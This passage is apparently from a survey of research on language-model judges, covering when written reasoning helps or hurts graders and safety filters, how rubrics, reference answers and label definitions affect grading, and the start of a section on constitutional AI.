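Sharpening may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's spread shrank more than Llama's, yet reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6. The smaller models probably also lost accuracy because they reasoned badly. The experiment used one prompt for each format and a single short explanation per verdict. Under the theory, verdicts should be averaged over several explanations, which might have restored some of the spread.

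### Naming a winner

A judge can also pick the better of two answers without scoring either. In this format, the small judges needed their reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B chose the right answer in 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs when it wrote its reasoning first and in 33.4% when it didn't. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so without reasoning the model tended to favour the worse answer.

The judge could tell the answers apart, though. When it scored both answers in the same prompt, again without explanation, its accuracy was 80.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing two scores serves as an intermediate step. To name a winner immediately, the judge must assess and compare both answers before writing anything, which may be too much for a small model.

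When GPT-4o named the winner without reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Intermediate steps also lowered its accuracy when it ranked longer lists. On RM-Bench, where each question has six answers, its accuracy was 69.4% when it wrote the ranking directly and 61.7% when it first wrote out a preference for every pair. Direct ranking was also more accurate on the other two test sets.

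### Safety filters at a strict threshold

A sharpened score causes a different problem for a safety filter, which has to separate unsafe texts from safe ones at a threshold. Chegini and colleagues compared filters with and without reasoning on nine safety datasets. They also tested hallucination detectors, which check whether an answer's source documents support it.

They trained one of their filters, Llama-3-8B, on about 128,000 examples with reasoning and labels from GuardReasoner, an earlier project on safety classifiers that reason. The table gives the filter's average results in percent. The trained model's accuracy without reasoning is calculated from the change that Chegini and colleagues report.

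| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| After training | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |

After training, the filter was more accurate with reasoning, but at the strict threshold it caught only about a third as many unsafe texts as it did without reasoning. Most of this gap appeared during training, since the untrained model's recall differed by only 2.3 points between the two modes. Training on reasoned examples improved the model's immediate verdicts at the strict threshold and worsened the ones it gave after reasoning.

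Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 990 false alarms among the 99,000 safe prompts. At that rate, the trained filter would catch 138 unsafe prompts with reasoning and 400 without it. With reasoning, about one in eight flagged prompts would be unsafe, compared with about two in seven without it.

The filter could catch far more at its default threshold of 0.5, where its recall with reasoning was 76.9%, but it also wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, which would mean about 15,000 false alarms. These figures only roughly indicate how a real service would perform, because the researchers set the strict threshold separately for each dataset and then averaged the results.

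Results on some datasets were much worse than the average. On replies to the XSTest prompts, which include the question about killing a Python process, the trained filter with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe replies at its default threshold but none at a 1% false alarm rate.

All five untrained models that were not built for reasoning had lower average recall on safety data when they reasoned. The gap ranged from about 2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 18 for the smallest Llama. QwQ-32B, which was built for reasoning, had a recall of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without it. The disadvantage generally shrank as the permitted false-alarm rate rose to 3% or 5%.

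An overall measure such as ROC-AUC can hide losses at low false-alarm rates. Reasoning generally improved ROC-AUC for Lynx-8B, a hallucination detector, but the detector did worse with reasoning at false-alarm rates below 1%.

### Growing confidence in false alarms

Reasoning can remove many false alarms and still make a strict filter worse. In one comparison at the ordinary threshold, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. But a strict filter's performance depends on the scores of the remaining false alarms, which reasoning tends to push close to 1.

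Chegini and colleagues tracked this process by interrupting the reasoning after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Averaged over all false alarms, it rose steadily to near certainty in both safety and hallucination detection.

Part of that rise comes from the method, because the average includes only texts the model flagged. The distribution of all scores is better evidence. With reasoning, most of the trained filter's scores on safety data were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it got wrong. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7.

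A filter that answers immediately might score the server question 0.6 and a real request for help with an attack 0.9. If it first writes "the user asks about killing", it might score both 0.99.

### Asking for confidence, and combining scores

One possible way to avoid the problem is to ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared this with the probability of the label word. The table gives average recall (%) on the safety data at a 1% false-alarm rate.

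| Source of the score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 16.8 | 30.6 |
| Stated confidence | 15.5 | 10.0 |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but it was still only half as good as the label probability without reasoning. The stated confidence caught nothing on four of the nine datasets with reasoning and on five without it, probably because a model states only a few different values. If 2% of safe texts share the highest value, a threshold that flags any of them flags all of them, so the filter can't flag anything without exceeding the 1% limit on false positives.

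An instruction to be cautious worked better. When the prompt said to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain, recall with reasoning on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. Verdicts given without reasoning were still better overall.

The most promising remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. A safe text that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without gets about 0.65, while an unsafe text with scores of 0.99 and 0.80 gets about 0.90. The verdict without reasoning takes only one token, so adding it to the reasoning run takes little extra computation.

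Averaging worked especially well on CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic used to test hallucination detection. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped even at this strict threshold because the model made few false alarms on these questions (2.4% at its default setting). The average was less reliable on the safety data. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gave the best accuracy (82.2%), but its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning.

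### Consistency without an answer key

Some of the broadest evidence in favor of reasoning comes from SAGE, a test of whether judges contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 650 questions with six answers each and needs no human labels. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The other is the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which detects circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

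In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the differences between them were subtle.

Thirteen judges took the test twice, once explaining each verdict before giving it and once giving only the verdict. On easy pairs, ten contradicted themselves more often without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of contradiction rose from 22% to 36% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 7.2% to 8.2%. On hard pairs, seven judges were less consistent without the explanation and six were more consistent.

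Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker judges need explanations on hard pairs and stronger ones don't. That fits some of the results, but GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent judge on hard pairs, and its contradictions fell from 50% to 42% without explanations. The comparison also may not have switched reasoning off for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which can reason before replying, so asking them for only the verdict may have removed just the visible explanation.

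A judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. Among the thirteen judges, those that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). But this compares different models, so it doesn't establish that a single model becomes more accurate when an explanation makes it more consistent. Wang and colleagues even found that reasoning made severe position bias, in which the order of the answers changes the verdict, more common in their judges.

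In SAGE's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became slightly more consistent as its reasoning effort setting rose from low to high. But when several copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model debated each pair before deciding, contradictions on easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, debate also made verdicts less consistent on easy pairs, but more consistent on hard ones.

### Graders trained to reason

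Most of the judges discussed so far were general-purpose models that had learned to reason, if at all, by solving problems. Others learn to reason as part of learning to grade, and their results are stronger evidence that reasoning helps with grading.

Chegini and colleagues note that GuardReasoner, which learns from written reasoning, achieved strong F1 scores as a safety classifier, and that the larger Lynx hallucination detectors, trained in a similar way, outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. These results measure overall performance, and a model that does well overall can still have poor recall at a strict threshold. But such training doesn't always reduce recall at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Lynx-8B's recall was higher than that of the Llama model without this training, by 14.5 points with reasoning and 17.5 points without reasoning.

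Some reward models, the graders that supply scores during training, write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Wang and colleagues cite Ankner and colleagues' *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) as an example. Generative verifiers similarly write out a check of a solution to a math problem before judging whether it is correct. Both should do best where the written check can uncover a definite mistake, such as a sign error.

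More recent judges learn by reinforcement, with rewards for correct verdicts. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies from 2025 in which such training improved evaluation. Such training avoids the problem with hindsight rationales, because the judge has to write its reasoning without knowing the label. But it may encourage sharpening. If a judge can tell only that an answer is 60% likely to be correct, it earns the most reward by saying "correct" every time, and it gets no reward for expressing the remaining doubt.

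Feng and colleagues tested one such family, JudgeLRM, on SAGE's hard pairs. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model contradicted itself, so lower is better. M-Prometheus is a family of judges trained from the same base models on examples of graded answers.

| Size | Base model | JudgeLRM | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 69% | 76% | 49% |
| 7 billion parameters | 82% | 64% | 53% |

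Reinforcement learning made the larger judge more consistent and the smaller one less consistent. M-Prometheus improved more at both sizes. The two model families were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it suggests that good grading examples are at least as valuable as reasoning.

### Results with current models

Much of the evidence above comes from old or small models. Recent experiments with frontier models have found smaller effects on average, and one consistent loss.

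In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were correct. Each judge saw the official answer. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed it by about 0.1 points. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, the lower setting changed 13.5% of verdicts but moved accuracy by 0.3 points, so it corrected and spoiled nearly equal numbers of verdicts.

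A judge with the official answer mainly has to check whether two answers match, which takes little reasoning even when the exam question is hard. The experiment also compared more reasoning with less, rather than with none. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers treated as correct whatever verdict at least 90% of their judge configurations had reached. If extra reasoning let a few judges notice a mistake that the rest had missed, those judges would have been marked wrong.

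*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models as classifiers that detect attempts to manipulate an AI system through its prompt. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, every model had a lower F1 score with reasoning than without. The study's explanation is that the instructions were already explicit, so reasoning added complexity without any benefit. However, reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and to low effort for the GPT models, and a larger budget might have changed the result.

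Moral questions have no answer key, so *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) measured agreement among five frontier models with reasoning on and off. Krippendorff's alpha was almost the same in the two modes (0.78 and 0.79). On 21 scenarios that had divided the models, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but this could be due to chance. Reasoning had a clearer benefit for fairness, making three of the five models more consistent in their judgements across demographic groups and none less consistent.

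Reasoning in that study ranged from an average of 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Two experiments that both switch reasoning "on" may therefore test very different things.

### Task, format and threshold

The disagreement arises in good part because some verdicts depend on steps that the grader can check and others don't. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off, on three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped only a little and sometimes made results worse. In the individual cases they read, the researchers found that reasoning did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

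*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, also found larger gains on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended writing. The 8-billion-parameter models it tested benefited clearly, while larger ones gained little. Zhang and colleagues also saw less room for improvement in larger models, which already judged well without reasoning.

Whether reasoning helps doesn't depend on the task alone. One part of RewardBench is mostly programming and mathematics, where reasoning ought to help. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Wang and colleagues' judges on that part, using the mean.

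| Judge | Scoring one answer, with reasoning | Scoring one answer, without | Naming a winner, with reasoning | Naming a winner, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 81.9 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.2 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 61.3 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 44.1 |

On the same questions, the small judges did 10 to 16 points better without reasoning when they scored answers separately, but 13 to 26 points worse when they named a winner. Separate scores have to preserve small differences in quality, which sharpening erases. Naming a winner only requires getting the order right, and a small model seems to need some written steps for that. The small judges wrote only brief explanations and weren't built for long reasoning, so they may not have checked the programs and calculations properly. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 models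 could reason at length, but they always chose between two answers, so their gains in mathematics and programming may not carry over to a grader that scores one answer at a time.

The third consideration is the threshold. A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't need one, so accuracy is a reasonable measure. For a safety filter, the important measure is the share of safe texts that still score near 1 after reasoning. Reasoning can help even a strict filter if that share is below the false-alarm rate the service can tolerate, as it may be on material like CovidQA. If the share is higher, better average accuracy won't make up for it.

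Reasoning also uses more tokens than an immediate verdict. With Qwen3-4B, it used 3.4 times as many on a safety dataset and 11.2 times as many on a dataset of general instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a router, to decide for each pair of answers whether the judge should reason. On material similar to its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the computation. Where it was more accurate, it must have skipped reasoning on some pairs where reasoning would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

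The router learned to maximise correct verdicts within a budget. A router for a safety filter would instead need to catch as many unsafe texts as possible at the tolerated false-alarm rate. It might have to skip reasoning on some texts even where reasoning makes the verdict more likely to be right, because a few confident mistakes would force a higher threshold for all the other texts.

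## Experiments that change the grading criteria

A judge that reasons before its verdict may be working out what counts as a good answer as well as deciding whether this one qualifies. Written criteria settle the first question in advance. A judge told only to flag "unsafe" prompts might need a few sentences to define the word before it can clear the server question. If it is given the definition "unsafe if it seeks help to injure a person", it has little left to work out.

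If reasoning mostly does that first job, it should help judges with vague instructions and do little for judges with clear ones. Researchers can test this by adding and removing parts of the instructions.

### Criteria in place of reasoning

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers to open-ended tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The tasks came from BIGGEN-Bench, which has hand-written criteria and covers nine kinds of work, such as following instructions and using software tools. The full prompt contained a rubric, which named the quality to assess and described each of the five scores, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The researchers then removed the rubric, the reference answer or both. They had GPT-4o score each answer five times, averaged the scores and measured how well the averages correlated with human scores.

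| Material in the prompt | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Rubric only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made practically no difference when the prompt included the rubric. It helped when the rubric was missing, and it helped most when the reference answer was missing too. Removing both lowered the judge's performance by 0.242 when it gave only a score, and reasoning recovered just 0.065 of that, or about a quarter.

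When the judge had only the reference answer, averaging several scores helped about as much as reasoning did. The judge's single most probable score correlated with human scores at 0.507 without reasoning and 0.571 with it, while the average of five scores without reasoning correlated at 0.570. An average keeps small differences that a single score hides, as in the experiments on sharpening.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) asked the same question about codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for human annotators. A codebook gives background, defines each category and usually includes worked examples. The three they used came from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in chat messages from a game in which players contribute to a common fund. The other two classify how strategically a player is thinking. A level-0 player doesn't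 think about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy, in percent, measured against labels that two human annotators both chose. Some figures are the sum of a reported accuracy and a reported change in accuracy.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategy in a voting game | Strategy in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
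| One-line definitions, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| One-line definitions and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

When GPT 5.4 had the full codebook text, reasoning changed its accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With only one-line definitions, the effect of reasoning ranged from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 11.5. The loss came in the voting game, where the model had to reason about a technical scale that the definitions didn't explain. Adding the codebook's explanation of that scale raised accuracy by 34 points.

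Promises are the exception. The full instructions barely improved on the one-line definition, and they removed the gain from reasoning, lowering accuracy with reasoning from 82.7% to 73.0%. Using 21 classified messages as examples raised accuracy far more. GPT 5.4 presumably didn't need an explanation of what a promise is, but it did need information about where these annotators drew the line, which examples show better than a definition does.

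With the full text in the prompt, reasoning still helped weaker models on promises, by 6.5 to 9.4 points. On the voting game, it helped only the smallest of the four models. Clear criteria can therefore replace reasoning more completely for a strong model than for a weak one.

Two features of the experiment favour the codebooks. The researchers used only messages on which both annotators agreed, which excluded the doubtful cases where further thought might matter most. The strategy codebooks are also based on a formal theory, which makes them more exact than most grading instructions could be.

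### Exam questions with an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) compared two ways to tell a judge what a good answer looks like, grading criteria and official answers, on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They included short answers, essays, mathematical work and drawings, which the models described in words. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Including some further tests, the study produced 5,760 verdicts.

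More effort improved a model's answers. Luna's answers earned 79.0% of full marks at low effort and 93.4% at high effort. But changing the effort of a model that was grading moved the average mark by at most 0.6 percentage points. Two larger and more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheaper ones. More effort did make a judge more consistent. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its marks was 8.0 points at low effort and 3.8 at high effort.

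Like Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of reasoning effort, this compares more reasoning with less, not with none.

Lin next took twelve of the questions and removed first the criteria, then also the official answer, from the judges' prompts. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation was 0.880 with both and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the average mark rose by 7.4 points.

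Without the official answer, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones as widely as before on the mathematics question and one civics question, where they could work out the correct answer themselves. On questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Effort also began to matter, because grading without an official answer is much like answering the question, and reasoning helps with that. Luna's marks differed from those given under the full instructions by an average of 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 at high effort.

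The intraclass correlation depends on how widely the answers' marks are spread as well as on how much the judges disagree, so it can fall even when judges disagree no more than before. Suppose that their disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' average marks have a standard deviation of 0.22, the coefficient is about 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the marks' standard deviation is only 0.043, the coefficient drops to about 0.43. Both spreads come from Lin's study, the wider one from questions with a single detailed criterion and the narrower one from a group of six questions, mostly free writing, for which the examiners had published no criteria. The judges disagreed with one another about equally on both groups, but they gave all the free-writing answers similar marks.

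The finding that criteria add nothing rests on very few questions. Three of the twelve were essays with no official answer, so the judges had no guidance for grading them when Lin removed the criteria. The essays received nearly equal marks under every set of instructions, and only five of the twelve questions clearly separated the six sets of answers. Each judge graded each answer once in this part of the study, and no human examiner marked any of the answers. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average, but those are the two easiest cases to grade.

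### Why the two studies disagree

For GPT-4o on open-ended tasks, the rubric mattered more than the reference answer. With reasoning, removing the rubric lowered the correlation with human scores by 0.075, and removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.028. For Llama-3.1-70B, the other judge that Yamauchi and colleagues tested, the corresponding drops were 0.086 and 0.060. In the exam study, removing the criteria made grading no worse as long as the official answer stayed.

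The kind of task is probably part of the explanation. The official answer to a short geography question already contains most of what the examiner wants, so a list of criteria repeats it. A reference answer to an open-ended task is only one of many good answers, and it doesn't show which of its features matter. Kumar and colleagues' judge, for example, wrongly counted facts as errors when they were missing from a human summary.

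Results on Yamauchi and colleagues' second dataset, EvalBiasBench, support this explanation. The dataset pairs correct answers with flawed ones designed to exploit judges' biases. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well five scores from the same judge agreed. For GPT-4o without reasoning, alpha was 0.855 with the full prompt, 0.856 without the criteria and 0.647 without the reference answer. The same judge therefore relied on different parts of the prompt when the task changed. However, GPT-4o had written the criteria for this dataset, so they may have given it little new information.

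The two studies also measured different things. Yamauchi and colleagues compared judges with people, while Lin compared judges with one another. Suppose human examiners deduct marks for poor spelling and the criteria mention it. Without the criteria, six judges might all ignore spelling, and they would still agree with one another as much as before, even though their grades would match the examiners' less closely.

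Something like this happened on BIGGEN-Bench. When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, removing the rubric barely changed alpha (0.908 with it, 0.909 without) but lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591. A researcher who measured only consistency would have concluded that the rubric was useless here too. The comparison isn't exact, because alpha here measures agreement among repeated scores from one judge, while Lin measured agreement across six judges. But judges trained on similar text may well agree with one another on scores that people wouldn't give.

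Lin also didn't test a prompt with criteria and no official answer. The conclusion that "the official answer does nearly all the work" depends on that condition, because the criteria alone might also have provided most of the benefit. Yamauchi and colleagues did test each text alone, and their results suggest that one can partly replace the other, since each mattered much more when the other was missing. With reasoning, GPT-4o lost a total of 0.103 when the texts were removed one at a time, but 0.179 when both were removed together. Llama lost 0.146 and 0.295, respectively.

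The judge models also differ in age. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a newer model might apply the standard correctly without written criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested current models on hundreds of sentences that people had scored for sentiment and toxicity on a seven-point scale. With longer prompts that described each score and included more examples, agreement with people on sentiment, measured by alpha, stayed at about 0.96. For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941, and the average error fell from 0.68 points to 0.50.

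People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (0.68 versus 0.86), so the human standard for toxicity was harder for the judges to infer. Detailed instructions can evidently still help current models in such cases. However, the prompts changed the descriptions and the examples together, and some of the reduction in overall bias came from fixing one awkward scale. On that scale, which ran from −3 to 3, the judges tended to rate toxicity too high, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

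A developer who has official answers should therefore give them to the judge first and expect detailed criteria to add little. For open-ended work, criteria are the safer choice, but developers can only tell whether they work by comparing the judge's scores with human scores.

### Stricter judges and equal accuracy

Criteria can also change which mistakes a judge makes with little change in its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had current models mark exam answers using three prompts of increasing length. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, but leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% to 52.4%.

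The drop involves few verdicts, since an average judge made only about 21 errors in 600. The table converts the percentages into errors per judge.

| Prompt | All errors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20.3 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 19.3 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Long | 23.8 | 12.4 | 11.3 |

The long prompt prevented about four wrong acceptances and caused between seven and eight wrong rejections. The difference would matter if the judge supplied training rewards, because a lenient judge rewards some wrong answers and a strict one withholds rewards from some correct ones.

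Some of the extra rejections may be correct under the long prompt's criteria. That prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and to reject a response for a single critical error even if the result looked plausible. A response that reaches the official answer by a faulty argument could therefore fail under the long prompt and pass under the short one.

The scoring method would count such a rejection as an error, because for most items it treated the verdict reached by nearly all the judge configurations as correct, and two thirds of those configurations used the shorter prompts. Most of the additional rejections fell on 124 items where agreement was high but not complete, so a strict judge in the minority was wrong by definition. The researchers decided the correct verdicts for the 47 most disputed items by hand. On those items, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the short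 prompt to 66.3% with the long one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Besides the stricter rule, the long prompt contained principles for comparing answers, a five-step procedure and 14 worked examples, so the experiment can't show which of these made the judges stricter. The effect also depended on the model. With the long prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors rose from about 12 to 38 per 600, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 38 to about 32. Whichever prompt it had, about 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers it accepted, perhaps partly because it was judging answers by another Gemini model.

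### Definitions that compete with ordinary meanings

All these experiments assume that a judge applies the criteria it receives. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* by giving models the wrong definitions for labels. One item from e-SNLI says that a doctor and her assistant were looking through medical manuals, and asks whether it follows that a doctor is studying. The correct label is "neutral", because the first statement neither proves nor contradicts the second. When the researchers attached the definition of "neutral" to the label "entailment", Llama 3 answered "entailment", following the definition instead of the label's ordinary meaning.

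Across the whole dataset, models did this much less often. Mohammadi and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 over the five ways of mismatching the three labels and their definitions.

Assuming the researchers still marked answers against the ordinary meanings, a model that fully obeyed the definitions in the prompt would average −0.2 across the five mismatches. Three of the mismatches swap two definitions and leave the third in place, so the model would be right on a third of the items, which is no better than guessing, and would score 0. The other two move all three definitions, so the model would always be wrong and would score −0.5. GPT-4's 0.74 is far closer to what it would have scored by ignoring the definitions. The results on this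 task therefore suggest the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt.

Definitions had more influence on specialised tasks. With mismatched definitions, GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech and from 0.35 to 0.17 on posts about mental health. The researchers also compared correct definitions with none. The table gives the coefficient without definitions first, then with them.

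| Model | e-SNLI | Mental health posts | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 |

Correct definitions made all four models worse at judging pairs of sentences, a task that was probably common in their training data. Definitions helped all four models classify hate speech, where the dataset separates "hateful" text from merely "offensive" text. The mental health results were mixed.

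Definitions that a model wrote for each item improved every model's score on mental health posts, and GPT-4 reached 0.55. But the model wrote them after reading the most similar labelled posts, so they may have helped mainly by passing on information from those examples.

These models are several generations old, and GPT 5.4 clearly did use the definitions in the economists' codebooks. But the labels there were numbers, and "level 2", unlike "unsafe", has no everyday meaning that could conflict with the definition. A developer whose policy uses "unsafe" in an unusual sense can't assume that a classifier will follow the policy over the common meaning. Swapping two definitions and counting how many verdicts change would be an easy way to check.

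### How much detail is enough

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested how long grading criteria need to be. Four models rated 12,100 essays by learners of English without giving any reasoning. They received the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word version, or only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, both the full and the short rubric were better than none. The two versions gave almost the same agreement with experts, a quadratic weighted kappa of around 0.6. Where the full rubric was significantly better, the difference was less than 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric grew longer, because it gave higher scores.

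The test may have missed some of the value of the longer rubric. The experts' ratings were available only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida counted every score above 3 as high and every score below 3 as low. If the full rubric had helped a model tell a 4 from a 5, that improvement would not have changed the result.

Yamauchi and colleagues found something similar with finer human scores. When they removed some of the five score descriptions from GPT-4o's rubric, describing only the top and bottom scores worked at least as well as describing all five. A judge given descriptions of only a 1 and a 5 can apparently score most answers that fall between them. The middle descriptions are often the hardest part of a rubric to write, so a developer could try leaving them out first.

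Çelebi and Penczynski instead lengthened their codebooks by 50% to 275%, adding material such as explanations, reasons for the rules and more detailed criteria. GPT 5.4's accuracy did not change significantly, nor did it change when they added the same amount of irrelevant text. Both kinds of addition affected smaller models, but the effects largely disappeared once the prompt included examples. GPT 5.4 had lost more than 30 points on the strategy tasks when it had only one-line definitions, so extra detail seems to stop helping a strong model once the categories are clear.

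Detail might still make a judge less sensitive to accidents of wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied this with a method from educational testing. It assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ, and that the judge gives it a score of at least *k* with probability

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least *k*, and α describes how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that point. If α is 2, θ is 1 and β_4 is 0.5, the judge gives at least a 4 with probability 0.73. If a typo in the prompt raises β_4 to 1, the probability drops to 0.50, although the text hasn't changed.

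Choi and colleagues gave seven judges each prompt in its original form and in three copies with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They calculated how much the judges' scoring varied across the versions and treated variation below 0.10 as acceptable. A separate measure, reliability, is the share of the differences in estimated quality that don't come from uncertainty in the estimate.

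On a set of conversations, more detailed instructions usually made the judges' ratings less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When GPT-4o rated how engaging replies were, its variation fell from 0.52 to 0.16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings varied less on all five qualities tested. But reliability hardly changed, and the judges got no better at telling good replies from bad ones.

The researchers also asked the judges to reason before scoring. This increased the variation in 22 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality and reduced it in 12, although the researchers report that it brought further improvement. GPT-4o's variation on naturalness fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B varied more on all five qualities. Each figure comes from only four versions of a prompt, so small differences may be due to chance, but the results as a whole don't support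 adding reasoning to instructions that are already detailed.

Changing the scale had a larger effect on reliability. When the judges rated naturalness on five levels instead of three, reliability rose from between 0.57 and 0.87 to at least 0.91 for every judge. Some improvement was likely because a score on a finer scale can carry more information, but seven levels brought no consistent further gain.

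## Constitutions as grading criteria

A constitution has to cover almost anything a user might ask, so its principles, such as avoiding harm or respecting privacy, are much broader than a rubric's criteria. Two principles can favour different answers to the same prompt, and the constitution seldom specifies which one matters more, so the grader has to decide.

### From a principle to a training label

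Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses, so they wrote 16 principles and had a language model do the labelling. One principle tells the model to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

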